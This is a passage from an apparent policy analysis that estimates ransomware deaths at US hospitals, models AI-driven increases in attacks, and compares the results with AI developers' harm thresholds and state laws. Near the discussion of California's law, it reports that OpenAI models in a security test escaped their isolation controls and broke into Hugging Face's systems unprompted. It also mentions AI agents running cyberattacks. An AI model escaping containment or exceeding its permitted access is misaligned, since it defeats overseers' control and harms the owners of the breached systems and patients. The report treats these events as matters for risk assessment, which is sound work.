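| Increase in attacks | 2, 5 and 10 times | – | Test values | D: nobody has measured AI's effect |
| Added risk when no nearby hospital is working | Unknown | 1 to 5 times the usual | Test values | D: no study measures it |

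The count of attacked hospitals is probably too low. Lawfare's *New Data Quantifies Ransomware Attacks on Healthcare Providers* acknowledges that the THREAT database "likely under-captures" attacks. But the missing attacks are probably milder, so the calculation does not raise the count.

### Deaths per attacked hospital

The published Medicare results imply 69 to 76 deaths among patients who were in the 163 attacked hospitals when the attacks began. That is 0.42 to 0.47 deaths per hospital, or about one for each of the 74 attacks. Straw and colleagues express the same result as one Medicare death a month.

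The average of 0.45 deaths per hospital already includes attacks that did little damage. According to *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack*, about a quarter of attacks on hospitals did not affect care. An estimate that starts with a count of only disruptive attacks should therefore use about 0.6 deaths per hospital (0.45 ÷ 0.75).

Patients admitted after an attack began need a separate calculation. The average attacked hospital admitted 3,334 Medicare patients in 2019, or about 64 a week. With a fifth fewer admissions during the attack, it would admit about 51 in the first week. Multiplying 51 by the working paper's added risk of death, 0.43 to 0.54 percentage points, gives 0.22 to 0.28 additional deaths per hospital among these patients.

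The pandemic shows why this second figure deserves a lower grade. From April to December 2020, the hospitals that Roemer and Welch studied had 17% fewer stays unrelated to Covid-19 than the total a year earlier, a drop similar to the one at attacked hospitals. Deaths among those patients fell by only 5.5%, so their mortality rose 14%, from 1.92% to 2.19%. Mortality rose by a similar 13 to 15% in relative terms among patients admitted in the first week of an attack.

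Some of the pandemic rise probably occurred because patients with milder cases stayed away from hospitals, although strained hospitals may also have given worse care. Both explanations also apply to attacks, so the estimate includes these deaths but lists them separately.

### Extending the result to other patients

An attack also endangers younger people and older people with private Medicare plans. The calculation assumes that an attack raises their risk of death by the same percentage as for the patients in the study, not by the same number of percentage points. The table compares the two approaches, using the lower published estimates (34% and 1.27 points) and Roemer and Welch's figures for ordinary mortality from April to December 2019.

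| Age | Ordinary in-hospital mortality | Extra deaths per 1,000 patients at 34% | Extra deaths per 1,000 patients at 1.27 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–17 | 0.34% | 1.2 | 12.7 |
| 18–44 | 0.48% | 1.6 | 12.7 |
| 45–64 | 1.93% | 6.6 | 12.7 |
| 65–79 | 2.95% | 10.0 | 12.7 |
| 80 and over | 4.58% | 15.6 | 12.7 |

Adding 1.27 percentage points for everyone would nearly quadruple mortality among patients aged 18 to 44, which is implausible because many of them are in hospital to give birth or recover from minor surgery. There is also some direct evidence against a uniform increase. Straw and colleagues report that the published Medicare study found larger effects among patients in intensive care and those with several illnesses. During the New York nurses' strikes, mortality among much younger patients rose by nearly a fifth, but this was an increase of only 0.36 percentage points.

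The extra deaths can therefore be scaled up in proportion to ordinary deaths. There were 365,000 hospital deaths at all ages in those nine months, and 247,000 of them were of people aged 65 or over, a ratio of 1.48. In 2020, despite Covid-19, the ratio was almost the same, at 1.46. About 60% of people on Medicare had the traditional kind during the study, so:

**deaths among all patients per Medicare death = 1.48 ÷ 0.6 = about 2.5**

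The multiplier could be as low as 1.7, if attacks kill no one under 65, or as high as 2.7, if only 55% of older inpatients had traditional Medicare. It is slightly too high in one respect, because traditional Medicare also covers some younger disabled people, whose deaths the study already included.

The absolute method overstates deaths by about 80%. An attacked hospital had about 33 Medicare patients in its beds, which implies roughly 150 patients of all ages. Adding 1.27 to 1.40 percentage points to the risk of death for all 150 would give about two deaths per hospital, compared with 1.1 (0.45 × 2.5) under the relative method.

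The relative method is weakest for newborns. Births account for about 70% of hospital stays by patients under 18, and very few newborns ordinarily die. But a baby can be in great danger if the heart monitor fails during labour, as the Springhill case showed, and ordinary mortality is a poor guide to that risk.

### The starting estimate and its range

At the 2016 to 2021 rate of attacks, the central estimate is:

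- **patients in hospital when the attack began:** 27 × 0.45 × 2.5 = 30 deaths a year
- **patients admitted in the first week:** 27 × 0.25 × 2.5 = 17 deaths a year

The total is 47 deaths a year, or about 280 over the six years. It counts everyone who died in hospital because of an attack, including people who would otherwise have died elsewhere soon afterwards.

The low estimate is zero additional deaths at 30 days, because the working paper found no clear rise in 30-day mortality. A less extreme reading uses the paper's 30-day estimates, which are a little under a quarter the size of its in-hospital estimates. If that ratio applies to both groups of patients, about 11 of the 47 would otherwise have been alive a month later.

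For the high estimate, every input takes the top of its range, including possible deaths at neighbouring hospitals:

**27 × (0.77 + 0.28 + 0.52) × 2.7 = about 114 deaths a year**

All of these inputs are unlikely to be at their highest at once, so the true figure is probably well below 114.

### Two, five or ten times as many attacks

If attacks become more frequent but no more severe, deaths rise in proportion. Each attacked hospital accounts for 1.75 deaths: 1.125 among patients already there and 0.625 among those admitted in the first week.

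| Attacks compared with 2016–2021 | Already in hospital | Admitted in first week | Central total | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 27 × 1.125 = 30 | 27 × 0.625 = 17 | 47 | 114 |
| 2 times | 54 × 1.125 = 61 | 54 × 0.625 = 34 | 95 | 229 |
| 5 times | 135 × 1.125 = 152 | 135 × 0.625 = 84 | 236 | 572 |
| 10 times | 270 × 1.125 = 304 | 270 × 0.625 = 169 | 473 | 1,145 |

The low estimate is zero in every row because, if one outage causes no additional deaths at 30 days, ten outages of the same kind also cause none.

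Proportional scaling is reasonable here because even ten times as many separate attacks would rarely overlap in the same region. If about 123 attacks hit hospitals each year and each lasted 16 days, five or six would be under way at any time. If they were spread evenly over the country's 306 hospital referral regions, a new attack would have less than a 2% chance of hitting a region where another was already in progress, so most patients could still go to a working hospital.

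The multiples are test values, not forecasts of AI's effect, because Murray and colleagues' estimates of AI uplift are too uncertain to use directly. If AI alone doubled the number of attacks, only the increase from 47 to 95 deaths would be due to AI.

Attacks may also have doubled already for other reasons. Comparitech counted 292 attacks on American care providers in 2025. If 22% of them involved hospitals and each reached 2.2 hospitals, as in the THREAT database, they affected about 141 hospitals, five times the earlier average. But victims had acknowledged only about 35% of the attacks in Comparitech's worldwide count. If the same share applies to the American attacks, the acknowledged ones affected about 49 hospitals, nearly twice the average.

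The attack rate in 2025 was therefore probably between two and five times the 2016 to 2021 average, which would mean roughly 85 to 250 deaths a year before any further increase. Part of the difference comes from how Comparitech and the THREAT researchers find attacks, so the comparison is weaker evidence than either count alone. A forecast of AI's future effect should start from this higher range and apply only the increase expected after 2025.

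### Longer outages

A longer outage does not change how many patients were in hospital when it began, but it exposes more of those who arrive later. If each week adds the same risk as the first, then:

**deaths per attacked hospital = 2.5 × (0.45 + 0.25 × weeks)**

For an outage of four weeks, as long as the one in San Diego, this gives 3.6 deaths per hospital. With 27 hospitals attacked, the annual total would be 98 deaths, about twice the central estimate.

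The risk may not stay constant. If it halved each week as staff adapted and technicians restored systems, the four weeks would add 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.063 + 0.031 = 0.47 Medicare deaths per hospital, and the annual total would be about 62. The risk could also grow as staff tired and backup records went out of date. McGlave and colleagues compared patients by how long they remained in hospital during an attack, but only for periods of up to seven days, so their results don't show whether the risk rises or falls by the fourth week.

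This calculation depends entirely on the less certain figure for patients admitted after an attack began. If a change in the mix of patients explains all of their higher mortality, a longer outage adds no deaths to the estimate, and the annual total is 30. The method would then probably undercount deaths from a very long outage, because cancelled tests and treatments build up even if the hospital keeps its inpatients safe.

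### When every hospital in a region fails

Proportional scaling is least reliable when several hospitals in the same region fail at once. In past attacks, neighbouring hospitals limited the harm by taking in nearly all the displaced patients. Those patients had access to working laboratories and scanners, and staff at the attacked hospital had fewer people to look after.

Both advantages disappear if the neighbouring hospitals are also down. If the hospitals in the Medicare study treated a fifth fewer patients than usual, a hospital that could not turn anyone away would treat about 25% more patients than they did (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). It would have no more staff, and each patient would take longer to treat with paper records.

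No study measures how many people die in these conditions. WannaCry is the closest precedent, but most English hospitals were still working, and Ghafur and colleagues found that admissions at infected hospitals fell by only about 6%. Dameff and colleagues studied two San Diego hospitals that were crowded but could still use their computers.

To see how much the estimate depends on this gap, suppose an attack disables all 15 general hospitals in an average referral region for a week. Typical hospitals have about two-thirds as many Medicare patients as the hospitals attacked in the past, so scaling in proportion to patient numbers gives 15 × ⅔ × 1.75 = 17.5 deaths.

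The displaced patients have to be added. Roemer and Welch put the number of American hospital stays in 2019 at 35.4 million, which is about 150 a week at each of roughly 4,500 general hospitals. The 15 hospitals would normally admit about 2,270 patients in the week, and a fifth of them, or about 450, would ordinarily go elsewhere during an attack. The total is then:

**deaths = 17.5 × k + 450 × r**

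Here *k* is the added risk for patients at the disabled hospitals, as a multiple of the added risk in past attacks, and *r* is the added risk for each patient who would otherwise have gone to a working hospital. The table adds one such event a year to the central estimate of 47.

| Assumption | *k* | *r* | Deaths in the event | Annual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past risks apply, and displaced patients come to no harm | 1 | 0% | 17.5 + 0 = 18 | 65 |
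| Displaced patients face a small added risk | 1 | 1% | 17.5 + 4.5 = 22 | 69 |
| Risk doubles, and displaced patients fare like heart patients on marathon days | 2 | 3.3% | 35 + 15 = 50 | 97 |
| Risk rises fivefold, and one in ten displaced patients dies for lack of working care | 5 | 10% | 87.5 + 45 = 133 | 180 |

The highest result is more than seven times the lowest, though both assume the same number of hospitals and the same length of outage. None of the values of *k* and *r* is a measurement. The 3.3% comes from people with heart attacks and cardiac arrests, who are far more vulnerable to delay than most patients. If the added risk were five times the usual, in-hospital mortality among Medicare patients would rise from an average of about 3.7% to about 10% (3.7 + 5 × 1.27).

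The lowest row is probably too low, because it assumes that losing every alternative makes no difference to anyone. The highest row may be too high, but this is less certain. Staff could reduce deaths by moving some patients to other regions, bringing in equipment or restoring the most urgent systems first. A region surrounded by other cities would also cope better than an isolated one.

If one attack disabled every hospital in ten such regions, the same assumptions would give about 175 to 1,325 deaths. This range could be too narrow, since the ten regions would have to share outside help.

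### Better defence

Defenders could offset an increase in attempts by stopping more of them. If attempts double and the share that succeed halves, the number of attacked hospitals stays at 27:

**27 × 2 × 0.5 × 1.75 = 47 deaths a year**

To keep the number of successful attacks from rising, defenders would have to cut the success rate by 80% if attempts increased fivefold and by 90% if they increased tenfold.

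Hospitals can also reduce the harm from attacks that succeed. Suppose attempts rise fivefold, defenders cut the success rate by 70%, and tested backups and practice working on paper reduce deaths per attacked hospital by a third. The total would again be 47 (27 × 5 × 0.3 × 1.75 × ⅔). These reductions are assumptions, not estimates of what hospitals will achieve.

AI could have caused deaths even if the total stayed the same. If hospitals would have improved their defences anyway, deaths would have fallen to about 9 a year without the extra attempts (47 ÷ 5), and AI-enabled attacks would account for the other 38. If the improvements depended on AI, then without AI there would have been neither the extra attempts nor the better defences, and AI's net effect on deaths would be zero.

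### What the total leaves out

The estimate counts only deaths, and mostly those that happen in hospital soon after an attack. It leaves out patients who survive with a disability, a pressure ulcer or a longer illness. The London review of the Synnovis attack found 15 cases of moderate or severe harm and one linked death, but a single attack on a laboratory is too little evidence for a general ratio of injuries to deaths.

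The estimate also leaves out late cancer deaths. If each of the 27 hospitals delayed 100 cancer operations by two weeks, and each delay did as much harm as in the earlier breast cancer example, about 12 more people would eventually die (2,700 × 0.0045). The figure of 100 is only an illustration, but it shows that late deaths could add substantially to a central estimate of 47.

Distress from exposed records affects far more people than outages kill. Lawfare reports that the average ransomware attack on a healthcare provider exposed 229,000 patients' records in 2021, up from 37,000 in 2016, so the number of people exposed has grown much faster than the number of attacks. Some of these patients may come to serious harm, as happened at Vastaamo, but the calculation includes neither that harm nor the distress.

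There is very little evidence from poorer countries. The 59 studies that Straw and colleagues reviewed came from 13 countries, most of them rich and none among the world's poorest. The review covered only papers in English, so it may have missed some relevant work. Scaling the American estimate to other countries by population would be a mistake, because countries differ in how much their hospitals rely on computers and how far patients must travel to another hospital.

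The central estimate also leaves out deaths in diverted ambulances and deaths caused by failures of suppliers' systems, such as those that process pharmacy payments. Such deaths are possible, but the available studies don't give a rate that can be applied across the country.

### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their central values.

| Input changed | Range tested | Deaths per year |
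|---|---|---|
| Hospitals attacked per year | 27 to 141 | 47 to 247 |
| Share of extra deaths that would have happened within 30 days anyway | None to all | 47 to 0 |
| One region-wide failure each year | *k* from 1 to 5, *r* from 0% to 10% | 65 to 180 |
| Medicare deaths at neighbouring hospitals, per attacked hospital | 0 to 0.52 | 47 to 82 |
| Chance variation in the main mortality estimate | 0.12 to 0.77 deaths per hospital | 25 to 69 |
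| Deaths among all patients per Medicare death | 1.7 to 2.7 | 32 to 51 |
| Medicare deaths per hospital among first-week admissions | 0 to 0.28 | 30 to 49 |

The number of attacked hospitals has the largest effect on the estimate, even before adding uncertainty about AI. If attacks reached 141 hospitals in 2025 and AI then doubled the number of attacks, the central estimate would be almost 500 deaths a year, compared with about 170 if they reached 49. A national register of attacks that interrupt care would narrow this range without new medical research.

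The 30-day question matters just as much, because the answer would show whether the deaths represent years of lost life or only days. Researchers could answer it by following the same Medicare patients for a year after each attack. Neprash's new project on rural and safety-net hospitals, which McDill describes, may provide part of the answer.

Even complete data on ordinary attacks will not show what happens when every hospital in a region fails. Exercises could test how many patients neighbouring regions can take and how quickly, which would at least put limits on *k* and *r*.

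## How the estimates compare with the harm thresholds of developers and laws

Two American states use a figure of 50 deaths in a single incident to define a catastrophic risk from AI. The average attack behind the central estimate reaches 2.2 hospitals and causes about four deaths. The central estimate of 47 deaths is close to the states' figure but not comparable with it, because it covers a whole year rather than one incident.

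### What the thresholds count

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they test for and the safeguards they will add as models become more capable. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, reports that all the forum's members name advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but that thresholds for those threats are hard to set.

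OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's own standards, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with the law. Anthropic has a similar pair, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and a Frontier Compliance Framework for California. Google DeepMind has one framework, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

California's SB 53 has been in effect since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In the European Union, developers can follow the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act.

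| Framework or law | Harm that counts | Single incident required? | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No | Two capability levels, High and Critical |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses | Yes | Three capability tiers |
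| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | Catastrophic risks under California's law | Yes | Covers cyber offence |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | "Severe harm", with no number in the definition | Not stated | A key risk |
| California, SB 53 | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage | Yes | Only attacks by a model without meaningful human oversight |
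| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Yes | Same as California |
| EU code of practice | No fixed number | No | Names cyber offence as a systemic risk |

OpenAI's threshold for deaths is at least 40 times as high as the states'. The company says it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also address smaller harms. Its definition of "severe harm" does not require a single incident, so deaths from many attacks could in principle be added together to meet it. If AI caused a tenfold rise in attacks, it would account for about 426 of the 473 American deaths a year, and the deaths due to AI would pass 2,000 in just under five years.

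OpenAI closely tracks only dangers that meet five conditions, and hospital deaths that build up slowly may not meet two of them. The outcome must be "net new", meaning that nobody could have achieved it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021. Criminals were already attacking hospitals then, so only a much larger or cheaper wave of attacks would qualify. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, but these deaths would build up slowly and hospitals can improve their defences between attacks. This may matter little in practice, because OpenAI already tracks cybersecurity, and its High level covers models that could automate and scale up existing attacks. A model that made ordinary ransomware more common could therefore require safeguards, even if the deaths took years to reach OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

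Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish less that can be compared with an estimate of deaths. The threshold changes that Anthropic (2026) listed for its Responsible Scaling Policy up to May concerned chemical and biological weapons and the automation of AI research. The company covers cyber offence in its compliance framework for California. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a "heightened risk of severe harm". Whether 50 or 500 deaths would count as severe depends on how the company interprets that phrase.

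### Which cyberattacks the state laws cover

The harm threshold in *California SB 53* (2025) requires more than a large number of casualties. The model must also "materially contribute" to the harm and do one of several listed things, such as carry out a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

This wording leaves out much of what AI now does for criminals. Bitdefender concluded that in the 2026 attack on British schools, a person was probably reading the results and choosing each new task. If the attackers had disabled 100 hospitals in the same way, the deaths might not have met the definition, because a person was supervising the model. JadePuffer is harder to classify, since a person chose the victim but an AI agent ran the attack.

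The definition is a much better fit for an agent that attacks without instructions. In 2026, OpenAI models in a security test got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. A similar break-in that killed more than 50 hospital patients would probably meet the definition, while a criminal gang's AI-assisted attack with the same death toll might not.

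Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the law also excludes risks from publicly accessible information. A model that only repeated published advice to an attacker would therefore not create a catastrophic risk under the law.

"Materially contribute" is a different measure from AI uplift, which the estimates use and which is the harm with AI minus the harm without it. Suppose AI does half the work in an attack that the criminals could have completed alone. A court might find that the model contributed materially, but the number of deaths due to AI would be zero. For a given attack, the legal measure can therefore be broader than AI uplift, even though the law covers fewer kinds of attack.

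New York's law uses California's definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reported that the original version set the threshold at 100 or more deaths or serious injuries. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework mentions only "fatalities", although the California law it is meant to satisfy also counts serious injuries. But the framework gives 50 deaths as one example of severe harm, so it does not rule out counting injuries.

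### How many hospitals it would take

How many hospitals an attack would have to disrupt to cause 50 deaths depends heavily on whose deaths are counted and how long the outage lasts.

| Deaths counted | Deaths per hospital | Hospitals needed for 50 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare patients in hospital when the attack began | 0.42–0.47 | 107–118 |
| All patients in hospital when the attack began | 1.1 | 44 |
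| All patients, including those admitted in the first week | 1.75 | 29 |
| The same patients, excluding deaths that would have happened within a month anyway | 0.4 | About 120 |
| All patients in a four-week outage | 3.6 | 14 |
| All patients, with every input at the top of its range | 4.2 | 12 |
| Every hospital in one region fails for a week and the added risk doubles | 3.3 | 15 |

The range of 107 to 118 hospitals is the closest to the published evidence, but it is not a suitable test of the legal threshold because it includes only patients in traditional Medicare, while the legal threshold covers everyone. By the time 50 of those Medicare patients had died, about 125 patients of all kinds would probably have died. The central estimate for all patients is 29 hospitals. The laws require more than 50 deaths, but one extra death barely changes these numbers.

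The hospitals that criminals attacked between 2016 and 2021 were larger than average. An attack that reached dozens of hospitals would probably include more small ones. If the hospitals were of average size, the attack would have to reach about 43 of them, rather than 29, to cause the same harm.

Attacks this broad have happened. WannaCry infected 34 NHS trusts, and the 2021 attack on Ireland's health service led 31 hospitals to cancel services. Applying the American figure of 1.75 deaths to each infected trust would give about 60 deaths from WannaCry. The study by Ghafur and colleagues covered only deaths in emergency departments, so it neither confirms that total nor rules it out.

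Counting serious injuries could lower the number of hospitals needed much further. If three patients were seriously injured for every one who died, seven hospitals would be enough to reach 50 casualties. The Synnovis review found 15 cases of moderate or severe harm and one linked death, so three to one is not an extreme assumption. But most of those cases were moderate, and a court might not count moderate harm as "serious injury".

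Only the most widespread attacks could reach OpenAI's threshold of thousands, which would require at least 2,000 people to die or suffer grave injuries. Counting deaths alone, a one-week outage would have to disable about 1,700 average-sized hospitals, more than a third of those in the United States, and a four-week outage would have to disable about 830. The CrowdStrike accident disrupted 759 hospitals, though mostly for hours. An attack on that scale would probably disable every hospital in some regions, which would raise the risk to each patient and lower the number of hospitals needed, though by how much is unknown.

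### Deaths that never form one incident

If attacks became ten times as frequent but still hit the same number of hospitals on average, they would cause an estimated 473 deaths a year, more than nine times the states' threshold of 50. But the average attack, which hits 2.2 hospitals, would fall far short of that threshold. It would have to kill about 23 patients at each hospital to reach 50 deaths, 13 times the central estimate.

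The laws don't make clear what counts as one incident. If attackers broke into a supplier and 30 hospitals lost the use of their computers on the same day, a regulator would probably call it a single incident. If they instead used the same AI agent to attack the 30 hospitals separately over a month, just as many people could die, but a developer could reasonably count 30 incidents. AI makes this question more important because it lets attackers repeat similar attacks quickly and cheaply.

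Even when an attack is clearly a single incident, proving that it killed more than 50 people may be impossible. At 29 attacked hospitals, roughly 280 patients in the affected groups would ordinarily die. If the attack killed another 50, the total would be about 330, and chance alone would give the estimated excess a 95% confidence interval of about 15 to 85 deaths. Researchers could be confident that the attack had killed patients, but not that it had killed more than 50. Case reviews would not settle the question, because reviewers can rarely tell which patients would have lived without the attack.

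There is a good argument for the single-incident rule. Over enough years, almost any widely used technology contributes to more than 50 deaths, including the email systems that criminals use to send ransom demands. A threshold based on cumulative deaths would therefore cover too much to distinguish catastrophes, and ordinary criminal law already applies to each separate attack. These points support reserving drastic measures, such as halting a model's development, for the largest events, but they don't justify leaving several hundred deaths a year out of a developer's risk assessment. A developer could report expected deaths per year alongside the chance of a single catastrophic incident.

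### Whether hospitals belong at the centre of threat models

John Riggi of the American Hospital Association, who links worsening attacks on healthcare to AI, comes closest to putting hospitals first. His association treats these attacks as threats to life rather than as financial crimes. The best support for this position is the Medicare study by McGlave and colleagues, which measured the harm to patients across 74 attacks on hospitals. Threat modelers usually have to guess how much a successful cyberattack harms people. Since developers find cyber thresholds hard to set, a measured effect on mortality is a valuable starting point.

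OpenAI's threat model gives more weight to targets other than hospitals. The Preparedness Framework describes how a model at the Critical level could lead to catastrophe through "hacking military or industrial systems". OpenAI considers new methods of attack the most serious because they are unpredictable and scarce. GovAI's work on computer worms also concerns extreme cases, but emphasises how far an attack can spread rather than which industry it hits. Murray and colleagues measure harm in dollars, so their model gives hospitals no special weight either.

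The argument for putting power or water first is that an attack on either could affect more people. A long power failure would affect people who depend on medical equipment at home, as well as pharmacies and telephone networks. It could also disable every hospital in a region once their generators ran out of fuel, whereas an attack on one hospital group leaves other hospitals working.

The most harmful AI-enabled cyberattacks may well be on power and water rather than hospitals, even though there are good data on hospital deaths. A threat model built only on measured deaths would miss disasters that have not happened yet. Hospital data are still relevant to a long power failure, because many of the deaths would occur in hospitals. Estimating those deaths would require the same unknown quantities as estimating deaths from a region-wide cyberattack, namely the added risk at a disabled hospital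 and the risk to patients with nowhere else to go. Healthcare is therefore the best place to measure how outages cause deaths.

Others put more weight on defences than on the choice of target or on controls over AI models. CISA's finding that AI hacking tools exploit familiar weaknesses supports this view, as do the complaints Geller reports about healthcare's tight security budgets. OpenAI also urges governments to modernise their defences, though it sells AI to defenders and stands to gain from this advice. It lists "underfunded maintenance and recovery" among decades-old problems, and it also wants safeguards on models.

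The strongest reason to favour hospital preparation is that it works whatever tools the attacker used, including open-weight models that no developer can withdraw. A hospital that can work safely on paper has fewer deaths in any outage, including an accidental one. But each hospital has to prepare separately, while one developer's safeguards protect hospitals, power companies and banks at once.

Which approach saves more lives depends on how much AI increases attacks. Suppose AI multiplies attacks by *m*, controls on models prevent a share *c* of the added attacks, and preparation cuts deaths per attacked hospital by a share *d*. Controls save more lives than preparation when:

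**c × (m − 1) > d × m**

If controls prevent half of the added attacks and preparation cuts deaths by a third, each would save about 47 lives a year when attacks triple. Preparation would save more if attacks only double (32 lives compared with 24), and controls would save more if attacks rise tenfold (213 compared with 158). These shares are assumptions, but they show why people who expect little uplift from AI tend to have good reason to prefer preparation. Because nobody has measured *m*, it would be unwise to rely on either approach alone.

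### Decisions about releasing models

Developers' thresholds already affect what they build. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and said its largest planned training run remained on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the company released Astra on 3 September with stronger protections, as its first model at the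 Critical level.

OpenAI explained these decisions by citing what Astra could do and how securely the company could contain it. Its explanation did not include an estimate of how many people attackers might harm with Astra. Such an estimate would be relevant because the Frontier Governance Framework requires OpenAI to consider the "scale and probability of harm" that remains after safeguards.

The hospital evidence can help estimate the harm from releasing a model. If a developer expected a release to lead to attacks on 20 more hospitals in a year, the central estimate would be 35 deaths. If defenders used the same model to prevent 15 other attacks of the same kind, the net figure would fall to about nine. The estimate of deaths per attacked hospital is much more certain than the forecast of 20 attacks, so it would be a mistake to approve or block a release on the total alone. Developers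 could still use the calculation to see which forecasts would make the release clearly harmful.

### Reporting incidents and preparing hospitals

California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and any death or bodily injury resulting from loss of control over a model. A single death could therefore require a report if it resulted from loss of control, but an attack directed by humans would not qualify on its death toll alone.

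A deadline of days is too short for deaths that take months or years to find. The death linked to Synnovis became public a year after the attack, and the Medicare study appeared years after the attacks it covered. New York will require each report to explain why the incident qualifies, according to Morrison Foerster. That is difficult if the main reason is a number that nobody yet knows. The developer also cannot see what happened to the patients, and the hospital usually cannot tell which model the attackers used.

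The EU code partly avoids this problem because it also bases reporting on disruption. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), developers must report when their model has caused, or they reasonably suspect it has caused, a serious disruption to critical infrastructure. American regulators could similarly require a report when an AI-enabled attack disrupts a set number of hospitals for a set time. Under the central estimates, disrupting 29 hospitals for one week, or 14 for four weeks, would cause about 50 deaths. A trigger below these levels would be more sensible, since a report is meant to start an investigation, not to prove how many people died.

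Expected deaths per year are a better guide to spending on preparation than any catastrophe threshold. The 2016 to 2021 rate of 47 deaths a year across 4,500 general hospitals is about one death per hospital every 96 years. If practice working on paper and tested backups would prevent a third of those deaths, and preventing a death is worth $10 million (roughly the value American agencies use), the preparation would be worth about $35,000 a year to an average hospital, or about $175,000 if attacks became five times as frequent. These amounts are probably too low because they leave out injuries, later deaths from cancer and the hospital's own financial losses, but they are too high if most of the patients would have died within the month anyway.
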